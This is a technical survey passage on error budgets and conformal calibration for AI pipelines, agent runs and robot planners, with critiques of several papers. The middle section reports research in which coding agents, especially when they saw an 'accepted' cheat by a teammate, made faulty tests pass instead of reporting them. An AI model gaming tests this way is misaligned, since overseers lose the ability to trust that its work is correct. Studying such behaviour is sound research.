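If the result holds elsewhere, buying stage 2 from a different vendor would change a chain's error rate only through that stage's own accuracy. The choice of vendor would matter more for a checker, which should fail on different inputs from the component it checks.

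### Correlated errors across language models

Larger studies also find that different language models make many of the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions with four options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. In a separate set of 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% at random.

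Accuracy predicted agreement on wrong answers better than a shared developer did. Among the 71 models, two from the same company agreed on wrong answers 2.2 percentage points more often than otherwise similar pairs from different companies. If both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, they agreed about 13.5 points more often. These figures cover only cases where both models were wrong. Such agreement matters for voting, but a chain's error rate depends on how often both models are wrong, whether or not their answers match.

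Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how much language models err together when judging which of two responses is better. Three judges from different companies, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were each right on 91% to 93% of pairs. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Ten judges built from five smaller open-weight models had an average correlation of only 0.21, but the average of their votes was still as variable as that of 3.5 independent judges. This figure comes from the formula n/(1 + (n−1)ρ), where n is the number of judges and ρ is their average correlation.

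Here too, frontier judges from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 among three Gemini models. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) suggests reasons why coming from different vendors is weak evidence that models are independent, including overlapping public training data and common base models. In numerical estimation, *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found a correlation of 0.591 between the errors of different models, and the correlation was not clearly higher within a family. At 0.591, 30 answers are worth about 1.65 independent ones.

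Pairing a strong judge with a weak one reduced the correlation much more, to 0.07. Based on the average accuracies, two frontier judges would both be wrong on about 4.8% of pairs, compared with about 3.6% for a frontier judge and an open-weight judge, even though the weaker judge alone errs on about a third of pairs. The lower joint error rate helps a system that needs only one of its judges to be right. It doesn't necessarily help a majority vote, which was right on 93.3% of pairs with the three frontier judges and 91.5% with six frontier and five open-weight judges.

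The cause of the frontier judges' shared errors is unclear. Hossain and colleagues adjusted for how difficult the open-weight judges found each pair, and the correlation hardly changed. Li's explanation of shared difficulty therefore doesn't obviously apply, unless strong models find different pairs hard than weak models do.

Wrong reference labels are another possible cause, because good judges would all disagree with them. If 4% of the labels were wrong, and judges with a recorded error rate of 8% otherwise erred independently, the correlation would be about 0.48. Hossain and colleagues found that adding wrong labels barely affected the correlation among the open-weight judges, but those judges already made so many errors that a few more would make little difference.

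The figures are even higher for forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions correlated at 0.74 to 0.82, compared with typical values of 0.1 to 0.3 among people. Part of any such correlation comes from the events themselves, since a surprising outcome makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction.

Kim and colleagues found that a language model used as a judge overstates the accuracy of less accurate models because it accepts wrong answers that it would also give. If developers use such a judge to label failures in an audit, it will tend to miss those it shares with the components. The measured error rates and overlap will then both be too low, which is especially dangerous for a redundant system.

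### Failures that spread between agents

In the studies above, components fail together because they receive related inputs or have similar weaknesses. Agents that read each other's work can also cause each other's failures. Vaid (2026) studied this in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, using programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code failed it. Agents were instructed to report the faulty test instead of writing code to get around it, and an agent that made the test pass anyway was counted as cheating.

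Agents running GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 7% of the time when working alone. Vaid then put them in teams with a shared record of each member's code, in which a program labelled code "accepted" if it passed the tests. In these teams, 94% of agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

To test whether the record caused the cheating, Vaid showed agents the same cheat and changed only its recorded outcome. When the cheat was recorded as accepted, 96% of agents copied it. When the record also showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance, 68% did.

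The union bound still holds in such a team, but a developer may apply it to the wrong error rates. Two agents that each cheat 7% of the time when tested alone should produce at least one cheat in at most 14% of runs. But in Vaid's teams, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team's instructions saying that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. Lone agents that saw the sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team members with an empty record and no such sentence cheated in 4 of 68.

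The effect varied by model. One accepted cheat in the record raised GPT-4.1's cheating rate from 9% to 86% and GPT-5.6 Terra's from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

A checker can catch failures without stopping them from spreading. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but the rejected code stayed in the record, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw it cheated. A warning from an honest agent worked better if it came before the cheat was accepted. With the warning, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat was unlabeled in the record, and 82% when it was labeled "accepted".

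Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, planted one cheater in each, and showed every agent the code of six neighbours. On one problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. On a second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated, so an overlap measured on one task may be a poor guide to the overlap on another.

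Agents in one network influence one another, so they are not independent examples. An audit therefore has to count whole networks, which makes it expensive. Vaid's 12 networks contained more than 3,000 agents, but if a developer ran 12 networks and none failed, the developer could conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 22% of networks fail.

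## Calibrating the whole pipeline at once

Splitting the error budget equally among components allows for the worst case, in which no two components miss on the same input, and proving that their misses overlap can take thousands of labelled examples. A developer who can observe every component's score on the same examples can avoid both problems through joint calibration, which combines the scores on each example into one number and sets the threshold from these combined scores. The threshold then reflects how often the components fail together.

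### The maximum-score reduction

Suppose all K components use the same threshold q, and let s_k be component k's nonconformity score for its true answer. Component k's prediction set contains the true answer exactly when s_k ≤ q. All K sets therefore contain their true answers exactly when

max(s₁, …, s_K) ≤ q.

The developer computes the largest of the K component scores on each of n calibration examples and takes the ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉-th smallest of these maxima as the threshold. If the examples are exchangeable, so are their maxima, because the same calculation produces each one. The rank argument for a single component then applies to the maxima, so all K sets contain their true answers with probability at least 1−α, and at most 1−α+1/(n+1) if no maxima tie. The proof does not add error rates together, and it holds regardless of how the components' errors depend on each other.

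In this invented example, a retriever and a reader have a joint budget of 20% and nine calibration questions.

| Question | Retriever's score | Reader's score | Larger score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0.22 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 6 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| 7 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 8 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
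| 9 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The joint threshold is the eighth smallest maximum, 0.60. Splitting the 20% allowed error rate equally gives each component 10%. Each component's threshold is then its largest score, which is 0.85 for the retriever and 0.90 for the reader. Both components do badly on question 9, which joint calibration can count as one failure. The lower joint threshold gives smaller prediction sets with the same 80% guarantee.

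The amount of data needed for a finite threshold no longer grows with the number of components. Ten components with a joint budget of 5% need 19 examples instead of 199. Applying the binomial recipe to the maxima gives a PAC guarantee with 95% confidence and requires 59 examples instead of 1,058.

The reduction requires scores that do not depend on the threshold. This requirement fails if the retriever passes its whole prediction set to the reader, because the threshold then determines what the reader sees. Scoring the reader only on the annotated passage, as TRAQ does, avoids this. A developer could therefore calibrate a system like TRAQ jointly, without splitting its budget.

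### What joint calibration costs

Every calibration example needs a label and a score for every component. If one team has labelled passages for some questions and another has labelled answers for different questions, a developer can't compute the maximum for any question.

Replacing any component changes the distribution of the maxima, so the developer has to recalibrate the whole system. If the old labels describe the inputs and not the old component's outputs, the developer can reuse them, and most of the work is running the system again. Calibrating components separately does not always avoid recalibration. If the reader was calibrated on the old retriever's output, a new retriever changes the reader's inputs, and the reader's old threshold may no longer be valid.

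A joint guarantee also sets no limit for any one component. A single weak component can use the entire budget, and developers can't tell from the joint threshold which one it is. Sun and colleagues' separate stage budgets provide this information for a cascade. Developers who calibrate jointly may want to record each component's misses to get it.

### Scores on different scales

A common threshold works badly if one component's scores are much larger than the others'. In forecasting, for example, errors usually grow with time. If the score is the distance between a pedestrian's predicted and actual positions, the maximum score usually comes from the last step, and the first step gets a region as large as the last step's.

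Cleaveland, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction Regions for Time Series using Linear Complementarity Programming*, solve this by giving each step a weight w_t and calibrating

max(w₁s₁, …, w_T s_T).

If the calibrated threshold is C, the region at step t has radius C/w_t, so steps with small weights get large regions. Cleaveland and colleagues choose the weights on one part of the data and calibrate the weighted maximum on the rest, so the original proof applies.

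They tested the method on simulated pedestrians, forecasting 20 positions over 2.5 seconds with a 95% target. They used 50 paths to choose the weights and 596 to calibrate. Coverage of the whole path averaged 95.6%, compared with 99.5% when the error budget was split equally among the steps. The equal split used only about a tenth of its 5% budget, and its regions were much larger. For the altitude of a simulated fighter jet over 25 steps, coverage was 95.3% with the weights and 99.3% with an equal split.

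Using more data to choose the weights made the jet's regions slightly smaller but left less data for calibration. Coverage had a standard deviation across trials of 0.95 percentage points when 400 of the 1,000 calibration flights were used for the weights, and 0.77 points when 100 were used.

The rule for choosing the weights may not suit every user. Cleaveland and colleagues make the weights add up to 1 and minimise C, which is equivalent to minimising the harmonic mean of the radii. This mean depends mostly on the smallest radii, so the rule picks radii of 1 and 10 metres over radii of 2 and 5 metres. A different rule would be better for a planner that has trouble with large regions late in the path, and the guarantee would hold for any weights chosen on separate data.

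*Max-Rank* (Timans, Straehle and colleagues, 2023) removes differences in scale by replacing scores with ranks. The method ranks each component's calibration scores from lowest to highest, takes each example's highest rank across components, and finds the conformal quantile of these maxima. If the result is rank 180, each component's threshold is its own 180th smallest score. The table shows average interval widths, with coverage in brackets, for three datasets at a 90% target.

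| Data | Quantities predicted | Equal split | Maximum of raw scores | Maximum of ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Website traffic | 3 | 46.7 (95%) | 53.8 (91%) | 32.3 (91%) |
| River flow | 8 | 7.18 (92%) | 6.76 (90%) | 6.08 (90%) |
| Product prices | 16 | 794 (96%) | 582 (90%) | 564 (90%) |

For website traffic, the raw maximum gave wider intervals and lower coverage than the equal split. Joint calibration with badly scaled scores can therefore be worse than the union bound it is meant to improve on.

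The method of Timans and colleagues does not exactly keep the conformal guarantee for small samples, although they state that it does. Suppose two components have independent scores, the target is 90%, and there are nine calibration examples. The quantile is then rank 9, so each threshold is the component's largest calibration score. A new example falls below each threshold with probability 90%, but below both with probability only 81%. This happens because the method computes the ranks from the calibration examples alone, without the new example.

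The shortfall is at most K/(n+1), because leaving out one example lowers any rank by at most one, and at most K examples can share the same highest rank. With 100 examples per component, the shortfall is below one percentage point. This agrees with simulations by Timans and colleagues, in which independent components needed roughly 100 examples each. A developer who wants the exact guarantee can convert scores to percentiles using separate data.

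### The PASC experiment

PASC, Kotte's method for language-processing pipelines, uses the maximum of the raw scores. Cleaveland and colleagues had already proved a weighted version for forecasts, although Kotte presents PASC as the first method with a formal theorem that reduces joint coverage of several stages to a maximum score. Timans and colleagues trace the idea to a correction for multiple tests that Westfall and Young published in 1993.

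The pipeline finds names, links them to a knowledge base and assigns types. Kotte calibrated it on 1,000 examples of news text and tested it on 500. With a 90% target, the reported end-to-end coverage was 96.4% for PASC, 93.4% for an equal split, and 86.5% when each stage had its own 10% budget. Joint calibration is meant to avoid unnecessary coverage, and by that standard PASC did worse than the equal split, although Kotte counts its higher coverage as an advantage.

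The result also exceeds the theorem's upper limit, which is 90.1% for 1,000 examples. Tied scores could explain this, because the limit assumes there are none. PASC's coverage was 96.4% at both the 90% and 95% targets, which would happen if about 5% of the calibration examples had the same maximum score and both targets gave the same threshold. Kotte reports a cluster of type scores near 0.77, which may be the source of the ties.

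Kotte argues that the extra coverage has no downside, because the average prediction set had 1.083 members under all three methods. But the listed averages equal those for the third stage alone, so they appear to leave out the other two. Most failures under separate calibration seem to have come from the name finder, which had only 86.0% coverage in one test. Raising its threshold could have enlarged its sets without changing the reported average.

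PASC's lead over the equal split also depends on the setting:

| Target | Calibration examples | PASC | Equal split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1,000 | 96.4% | 96.5% |
| 90% | 1,000 | 96.4% | 93.4% |
| 90% | 500 | 93.4% | 93.9% |
| 90% | 200 | 93.4% | 96.4% |
| 80% | 1,000 | 76.6% | 88.7% |

At the 80% target, PASC's coverage was below the guarantee. Kotte suggests that the method works best with moderate error budgets, but the theorem applies to every budget. Coverage on a single split of this size varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 2.2 percentage points, so a shortfall of 3.4 points would not prove much by itself.

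Other results suggest that the calibration and test data were not exchangeable. At a 95% target, the name finder's coverage was 90.6%. When Kotte pooled its calibration and test scores and reshuffled them 200 times, coverage averaged 95.0%, with a standard deviation of 1.3 points. Kotte reasonably takes this as confirmation that the code is correct. But coverage on the original split was more than three standard deviations below the shuffled average, which suggests that the test examples were harder than the calibration examples.

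The results for unequal splits are also inconsistent with those for separate calibration. Kotte reports 83.4% coverage for budgets of 9%, 0.5% and 0.5%. Each budget is smaller than the 10% used in separate calibration, so each threshold should be at least as high, and coverage should be at least the 86.5% reported for that method. The two coverage figures can't both be correct if they come from the same scores and data.

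Kotte's figures may also be acceptance rates, because the listed scores use each model's top prediction instead of the true label. This matters most when Kotte applies the thresholds from news text to Twitter and Wikipedia, a change in data that the theorem does not cover. PASC and the equal split both reached 100%, while separate calibration fell to 64.8% and 59.0%. If the figures are acceptance rates, 100% means that the pipeline accepted every output on unfamiliar text, whether or not those outputs were correct.

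None of this affects the proof of the reduction. The forecasting experiments are simply much better evidence of its practical value.

### Choosing separate thresholds with a copula

A copula is a function that describes how several quantities depend on each other, apart from their individual scales. If u_k is a percentile level for component k, the copula C(u₁, …, u_K) is the probability that every component's score falls at or below its own level. If the components are independent, this probability is the product of the levels. By Sklar's theorem, the copula and the components' individual distributions together determine the joint distribution.

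For joint coverage of 1−α, the developer needs levels u₁, …, u_K for which C(u₁, …, u_K) is at least 1−α. Every copula is at least u₁ + … + u_K − (K−1), which is the union bound in another form. An equal split of α is based on this worst case, while a copula estimated from data can allow lower levels.

*Copula Conformal Prediction for Multi-Step Time Series Forecasting* (Sun and Yu, 2022) applies this to forecasts with a method called CopulaCPTS. The method splits the calibration data in half and uses the first half to estimate the distribution of errors at each future step. It uses these distributions to convert the errors in the second half to percentiles, then searches for the lowest percentile levels that cover a sufficient fraction of whole sequences. It converts each level back to an error threshold, so each step gets its own region size, unlike with a common threshold on the raw scores.

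The table compares CopulaCPTS with an earlier method that splits the error budget equally among steps. The target is 90%, and region sizes are comparable only within a row.

| Forecast | Steps | Coverage, equal split | Region size | Coverage, CopulaCPTS | Region size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated particles, low noise | 25 | 97.3% | 1.97 | 91.3% | 1.08 |
| Simulated particles, high noise | 25 | 94.5% | 5.80 | 90.6% | 5.27 |
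| Simulated drone | 10 | 91.6% | 32.2 | 90.0% | 17.1 |
| Daily COVID-19 cases | 50 | 95.4% | 610 | 90.5% | 409 |
| Vehicle positions | 30 | 98.8% | 397 | 90.2% | 127 |

The regions for vehicles were 68% smaller, because errors at neighbouring steps are closely related and the union bound counts them separately. *CoCAI* (2025), a later paper on anomaly detection, replaced the search for levels with a bounded optimisation and reports similar coverage with smaller and less variable interval adjustments.

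Sun and Yu's theorem states that coverage is at least 90% for any sample size, but the proof wrongly assumes that sequences of errors have a single ranking, as individual scores do. One sequence can have the larger error at the first step and the smaller error at the second, so the two may have no clear order. In the earlier example with two independent components, suppose the first half of the data is very large and the second half contains nine examples. To reach 90%, the method must cover all nine, so it sets each level to the highest percentile among them. Coverage of a new example is again about 81%, below the stated 90%.

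Using the same percentile level at every step restores the guarantee. The method then calibrates the largest percentile in each sequence, which is the maximum-score reduction with percentiles as scores. In Sun and Yu's tests, this version's regions were 16% larger for COVID-19 cases but 8% smaller for vehicles.

The gap in the proof matters less with ample data, and average coverage in the experiments was on target. The COVID-19 test had only 100 calibration sequences, split into two halves of 50. Coverage fell below 90% in one of three trials, which can happen even with a valid marginal guarantee. Sun and Yu recommend the method only when calibration data are abundant.

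A copula estimated for some steps may also be wrong for later ones. Sun and Yu forecast COVID-19 cases 14 days ahead by feeding a seven-day model's predictions back into it. Coverage was 88.2% when they reused the copula from the first seven days and 90.1% when they re-estimated it.

### Forecasting from a single series

Cleaveland et al. and Sun and Yu both calibrate on many independent sequences, such as the paths of different pedestrians. A wind farm has only one history of power output, and the overlapping windows a developer could cut from it are not exchangeable, so the rank argument fails.

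*Conformal Prediction for Multi-Step Forecasting* (He and Yang, 2026) presents TRACK-J for this case. TRACK-J also reduces a whole forecast to one score, but uses an average instead of a maximum. For each of the next H steps, it divides the squared forecast error by the recent average squared error at the same distance ahead, so that errors at distant steps do not dominate the score merely because they are usually larger. The score is the mean of these H ratios.

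The average allows a large error at one step if the others are small. With 25 steps and a threshold of 1, the region includes a path whose error is five times the typical size at one step and zero at the rest. For a robot that must avoid a collision at every step, a limit on the maximum error would usually be better.

TRACK-J also adapts its threshold to current conditions, such as the weather, by giving more weight to past scores from similar conditions. He and Yang can therefore bound the error in coverage for particular conditions as well as on average. No distribution-free method can give a useful guarantee for particular conditions, so He and Yang assume that the process is stationary (its statistical behaviour does not change over time), that the dependence between distant observations fades fast enough, and that the distribution of scores changes smoothly with conditions.

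Under these assumptions, average coverage differs from the target by at most a constant times

n^(−ζ/(2ζ+d)) + √((M + L + 2H)/n).

Here n is the number of usable past scores, d is the number of variables that describe the conditions, and ζ measures smoothness, where 1 is the smoothest case. M is the number of past errors used for scaling, and L is the number of observations used to fit each forecast. For a group of conditions that occurs a tenth of the time, the bound is ten times as large.

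The horizon H can grow with the length of the series, but the second term shrinks only if H grows more slowly than n. The first term shrinks slowly when many variables describe the conditions. In the smoothest case, halving it takes eight times as much data with one variable and 64 times as much with four. In tests on wind power and bicycle rentals, He and Yang found that their methods generally kept coverage closer to the target across different conditions, with competitive interval widths. But the theorem doesn't give the value of the constant, so it can't guarantee 90% coverage for a particular forecaster.

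### When joint calibration is possible

Li recommends joint calibration over modular certificates whenever a developer can get every component's raw scores on a shared calibration set. Joint calibration requires no retraining, and its benefit depends on how often the components fail together. The benefit was large for the pedestrian forecasts but would be small for Li's denial-of-service pipeline, where the two stages' failures were almost uncorrelated. The same reduction can cover an agent's whole run, although the agent's actions affect its later inputs.

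Besides separate vendors, Li lists other obstacles. Components may have different release schedules, their scores may not be comparable, or the developer may have only a log of passes and failures. Incomparable scores are the easiest of these to deal with, because converting them to percentiles using separate data makes them comparable.

Missing scores are an obstacle. If a vendor reports only that the true answer was in its prediction set, the developer can't tell whether a smaller set would also have contained it. The developer then has to use the union bound or a modular certificate, or count how often the assembled system fails at its current thresholds.

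Some vendors may let customers choose the error rate, which is enough for joint calibration if a lower rate only ever adds answers to the set. The developer can run each calibration example at 20 settings, ordered from the smallest set to the largest. The component's score is the number of the first setting whose set contains the true answer, or infinity if none does. The resulting guarantee is exact, but with so few settings the sets may be somewhat larger than necessary.

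## Guaranteeing a whole run of an agent's actions

An agent's actions change its later inputs, so a developer calibrating the steps of a run jointly has to choose carefully what counts as a calibration example.

### Why single steps make poor calibration examples

Suppose a developer records 50 runs of a travel-booking agent, with 20 steps each, and pools the 1,000 steps to set one threshold. The rank argument relies on being able to swap steps without changing their joint distribution, which isn't possible here because later steps in a run depend on earlier ones. If the agent picks the wrong airport at step 2, the next 18 steps start from that mistake. The 1,000 steps may provide little more information than 50 independent examples.

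The threshold also changes the inputs the agent sees. The agent acted alone while the developer was recording, but in use it asks for help whenever a prediction set leaves the next action unclear, and the answer may lead it to pages that aren't in the recordings.

The developer could calibrate each step number separately, comparing step 7 only with step 7 of other runs. This deals with the dependence between steps, but the threshold still changes the inputs. It also produces 20 separate guarantees, which the developer has to combine with the union bound.

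### Whole runs as examples

Whole runs can be exchangeable even when the steps inside them are not. Chen and Li (2026) prove this in *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* for language models that solve mathematics problems within a limit on output length. Each word of a solution depends on the words before it, much as an agent's step depends on earlier steps.

Let F₁, …, Fₙ be the calibration tasks and Fₙ₊₁ the new one. A fixed random procedure K, which mathematicians call a kernel, takes one task and returns a complete run with its score and grade. It uses fresh random numbers for each task. The joint probability of all tasks and runs is then

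Pr(F₁, …, Fₙ₊₁) × K(run₁ | F₁) × … × K(runₙ₊₁ | Fₙ₊₁).

Swapping two tasks together with their runs does not change the product. The first factor stays the same because the tasks are exchangeable, and the other factors just trade places, since each uses the same K. The runs are therefore exchangeable, whatever feedback, retries or differences in length occur inside K.

For an agent, K has to include everything that affects a run: the model, its instructions and tools, the environment, and the people it consults. The argument fails if the agent keeps notes from earlier runs, if a vendor updates the model, or if the agent finds files left over from an earlier run. It also fails if users come to trust the agent and start giving it harder tasks. Repeating a task doesn't create a new example, so 100 tasks with ten runs each count as 100 examples, not 1,000.

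The simplest use of this result is to calibrate one score for the run's final answer. Chen and Li's score measures how improbable the least likely tenth of the answer's words were under the model's own probabilities. The system shows the answer only if its score is below a cutoff. With 300 calibration problems and a 6.5% target, the cutoff is the 19th smallest score among the wrong answers. At most 18 wrong calibration answers score below it, so conformal risk control bounds the expected rate of showing a wrong answer at 19/301, or 6.3%.

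On olympiad problems, this lowered the share that an 8-billion-parameter model answered incorrectly from 30.3% to 5.8%, but also lowered the share it answered correctly from 29.3% to 16.7%. About a quarter of the answers it still gave were wrong, which the guarantee allows because it limits wrong answers as a fraction of all problems, including those the model left unanswered.

If the new tasks come from a different distribution, the expected error rate is at most α plus the total variation distance between the old and new distributions of scores and outcomes. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same event. In one test, Chen and Li calibrated a 4-billion-parameter model on easier problems, where it made so few errors that the cutoff accepted every valid answer. On the olympiad problems, the same cutoff gave error rates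 of 9.8% and 12.8% at two length limits, above the 6.5% target.

### One threshold for every step

A score for the final answer comes too late to prevent a robot from putting a metal bowl in a microwave. KnowNo, the robot planner from *Robots That Ask For Help*, calibrates on whole runs but applies the result at every step.

At each step, a language model proposes four possible actions, and the planner adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model gives each option a probability, and the option's nonconformity score is one minus that probability. If the prediction set contains one option, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person to choose.

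To calibrate, the developers label the correct action y_t for the input x_t at every step of each calibration run. The run's score is the score of its worst step,

S = max(s(x₁, y₁), …, s(x_T, y_T)),

and the threshold q̂ is the usual conformal quantile of these run scores. By the maximum-score argument, a new run has S ≤ q̂ with probability at least 1−α.

This is a statement about a complete run, but the robot has to act before it has seen the later steps. KnowNo's developers therefore prove that it can build the run-level set one step at a time, which they call causal reconstruction. The proof is one line:

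S ≤ q̂ exactly when s(x_t, y_t) ≤ q̂ at every step t.

The right-hand side means that each step's prediction set contains its correct action, and the robot can build each set from the current input alone. For example, if q̂ is 0.7, the robot keeps every option with probability at least 0.3. A run whose correct actions have probabilities 0.9, 0.35 and 0.8 has a score of 0.65, so all three sets contain the correct action.

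The proof depends on the run's score being the maximum of its step scores. If it were the average, as in TRACK-J, whether the set at step 1 included an option would depend on scores from steps that had not happened yet.

### Why runs of correct actions are enough

KnowNo's calibration runs contain only correct actions, so they include no situations that follow a mistake, but the guarantee holds without them.

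Imagine that each new task has a reference run, in which someone makes sure that every action is correct. Reference runs are exchangeable with the calibration runs, so with probability at least 1−α, every prediction set along the reference run contains the correct action. Now compare it with the robot's real run. There are three possibilities at each step:

1. The set contains only the correct action, and the robot carries it out.
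2. The set contains the correct action and others, and the person picks the correct one.
3. The set misses the correct action.

In the first two cases, the real run continues exactly like the reference run. The two runs can differ only after a miss, and by then the run already counts as a failure. The real run therefore fails with probability at most α, whatever the robot does after a miss.

This also removes the problem of the threshold changing the inputs, because the reference run is the same for every threshold. However, the guarantee doesn't limit the harm in runs that fail, because a run in which a robot stops after a miss counts the same as one in which it goes on to break things.

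Many tasks have more than one correct action, such as bringing either of two sodas. At each step, KnowNo follows the acceptable action to which the model gives the highest probability, which reduces all the acceptable ways of doing the task to a single reference run. In use, the robot lists its options in order of probability, and the person has to pick the first acceptable one. If the person picks the second soda instead, the choice is still correct, but the guarantee no longer covers the run.

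### The multi-step experiment and human help

KnowNo's developers tested the multi-step version on a robot arm that sorted three toy food items by a person's preferences, only some of which the robot knew. The target success rate was 75%. They compared KnowNo with Simple Set, which adds options, most probable first, until their total probability passes a chosen level. Simple Set has no guarantee, so they tuned it to plan as accurately as KnowNo in simulation. They ran each of the two methods 50 times.

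| Method | Correct plan | Task completed | Steps with help | Runs with help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% | 92% |
| Simple Set | 76% | 72% | 72% | 100% |
| No help | 41% | 38% | 0% | 0% |

The results are consistent with the guarantee but don't test it closely, since a success rate measured on 50 runs has a standard error of about six percentage points. KnowNo's standard procedure also exceeds its target on average, with about 80% coverage for a 75% target, because it uses 400 calibration examples and a PAC guarantee with 99% confidence. The completion rate is lower than the planning rate because the arm can fail to carry out a correct plan, and the guarantee does not cover those failures.

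The robot asked for help in 46 of the 50 runs, so the guarantee relied heavily on people. The proof assumes that people always answer correctly, and the experiments were designed so that they did. If some answers are wrong, the run's failure rate is at most α plus the average number of wrong answers per run, by the union bound. With three decisions per run and help on 58% of them, a person answers an average of 1.74 requests per run. If 5% of those answers are wrong, the guaranteed success rate falls from 75% to about 66%.

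Human errors add up over long runs even though α stays the same. At the same rate of requests, a 20-step run needs 11.6 answers, so a person who is wrong 1% of the time could add almost 12 percentage points to the failure rate.

### Data for a 20-step run

If a 20-step agent has a total error budget of 10%, an equal split gives each step 0.5%. Each step's threshold then needs at least 199 calibration runs to be finite, while run-level calibration needs at least nine. For PAC guarantees with 95% confidence, the minimum is 1,196 runs with the equal split and 29 with run-level calibration.

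Nine calibration runs are enough for a valid marginal guarantee, but the threshold they give is unreliable. Realised coverage would vary between calibration sets with a standard deviation of nine percentage points, and would fall below 80% for 13% of them. With 400 runs, the standard deviation is 1.5 points.

Labelling still takes a lot of work, because a worst-step score requires the correct action at all 20 steps of each run, or 8,000 labels for 400 runs. Labelling 400 examples for KnowNo's multi-step task took about four hours, compared with an hour and a half for single-step tasks.

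The agent asks for noticeably less help than it would under an equal split only when difficult steps tend to occur in the same runs, just as the benefit for a pipeline depends on its components failing together.

### The exact product and the usual approximation

Some developers have only a success rate for each step and want to estimate the success rate of the run. Let q_k be the probability that step k succeeds given that all earlier steps did. If a run succeeds exactly when every step does, its success rate is

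R = q₁ × q₂ × … × q_T.

This chain rule holds no matter how the steps depend on each other. If every q_k is 99%, a 20-step run succeeds 82% of the time and a 100-step run 37% of the time.

The later factors are hard to estimate because only runs without an earlier failure provide data. If 5% of the remaining runs fail at each step, about 129 of 1,000 runs have no failure after 40 steps. The rule also assumes that agents never repair a failed step, although real agents often do.

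Developers more often multiply the overall success rates p_k, which include runs that had already gone wrong. The coin example showed that this can be too high or too low. Lin and colleagues bound the error. Replace each q_k in the exact product with p_k, one at a time. No factor is greater than 1, so each replacement changes the product by at most |q_k − p_k|, and therefore

|R − p₁p₂…p_T| ≤ |q₂ − p₂| + … + |q_T − p_T|.

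Let R_{k−1} be the probability that the first k−1 steps all succeed, and let ρ_k be the correlation between that event and the success of step k. Their covariance is R_{k−1}(q_k − p_k), and dividing it by the two standard deviations gives ρ_k. Rearranging,

q_k − p_k = ρ_k √(p_k(1−p_k)) √((1−R_{k−1})/R_{k−1}).

For two steps that each succeed 95% of the time with a correlation of 0.3, q₂ is 96.5%.

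The last square root grows as failure-free runs become rarer. If every step succeeds 90% of the time and each R_{k−1} is estimated as if the steps were independent, a correlation of 0.1 changes the conditional success rate by one percentage point at step 2 and by 7.6 points at step 20. Lin and colleagues report that in a representative 20-step case, the total passes 1 once the correlations reach about 0.13, and steps with 90% success give the same figure. An error bound above 1 gives no information about a probability. The step success rates alone imply that the run succeeds at most 90% of the time.

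The bound is tighter when each step is more reliable. If each step succeeds 99% of the time and the correlations are 0.13, the bound puts the run's success rate between about 74% and 89%. But the union bound gives a higher safe lower limit, 80%, without requiring developers to measure any correlation.

In ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, Lin and colleagues also measured a positive correlation between success at a step and success at all earlier steps for both models they tested. Multiplying the steps' success rates underestimated the chance of a failure-free run at every length beyond a few steps, and the error stayed within the bound.

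The evidence from chains of questions was weaker. Only one of four conditions, the one in which the questions shared a context, showed a positive correlation, and its confidence interval barely excluded zero. With no true correlation, at least one of four independent 95% intervals would exclude zero about 19% of the time. A plausible reason for the difference is that an ALFWorld agent directly uses the results of its earlier actions.

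These results help diagnose overconfident agents. If successes at different steps are positively correlated, multiplying the true step success rates underestimates the chance that the whole run succeeds. So when the product of an agent's step confidences greatly overestimates its success rate, positive dependence between steps can't be the reason, and the developer should check the confidences themselves.

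### Harm per action or harm per run

Some safeguards check each action just before the agent carries it out. *CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) applies conformal risk control to such a safeguard for agents that operate phones. A model called the Guardian scores the risk of each proposed tap, swipe or typed text. If the score is at or below a calibrated threshold, the agent carries out the action. Otherwise, a second model, the Diagnostician, recommends asking the user, reconsidering or stopping.

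The calibrated loss is 1 when a harmful action passes the score check, and 0 otherwise. A 1% budget therefore limits harmful executed actions to 1% of all proposed actions. Feng and colleagues describe the budget as a limit on the share of autonomous actions that are harmful, which is a stronger claim because the agent does not carry out every proposed action.

They also report harm per executed action, but those figures are unreliable. For three of the eight methods they compare, harm per executed action is lower than harm per proposed action. That can't be right, because harm per executed action divides the same number of harmful actions by a smaller total.

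CORA does not bound harm per run either. With a 1% budget and 20 proposed actions per run, up to 20% of runs could contain a harmful action. With the 5% budget that Feng and colleagues tested and the same number of actions, every run could contain one.

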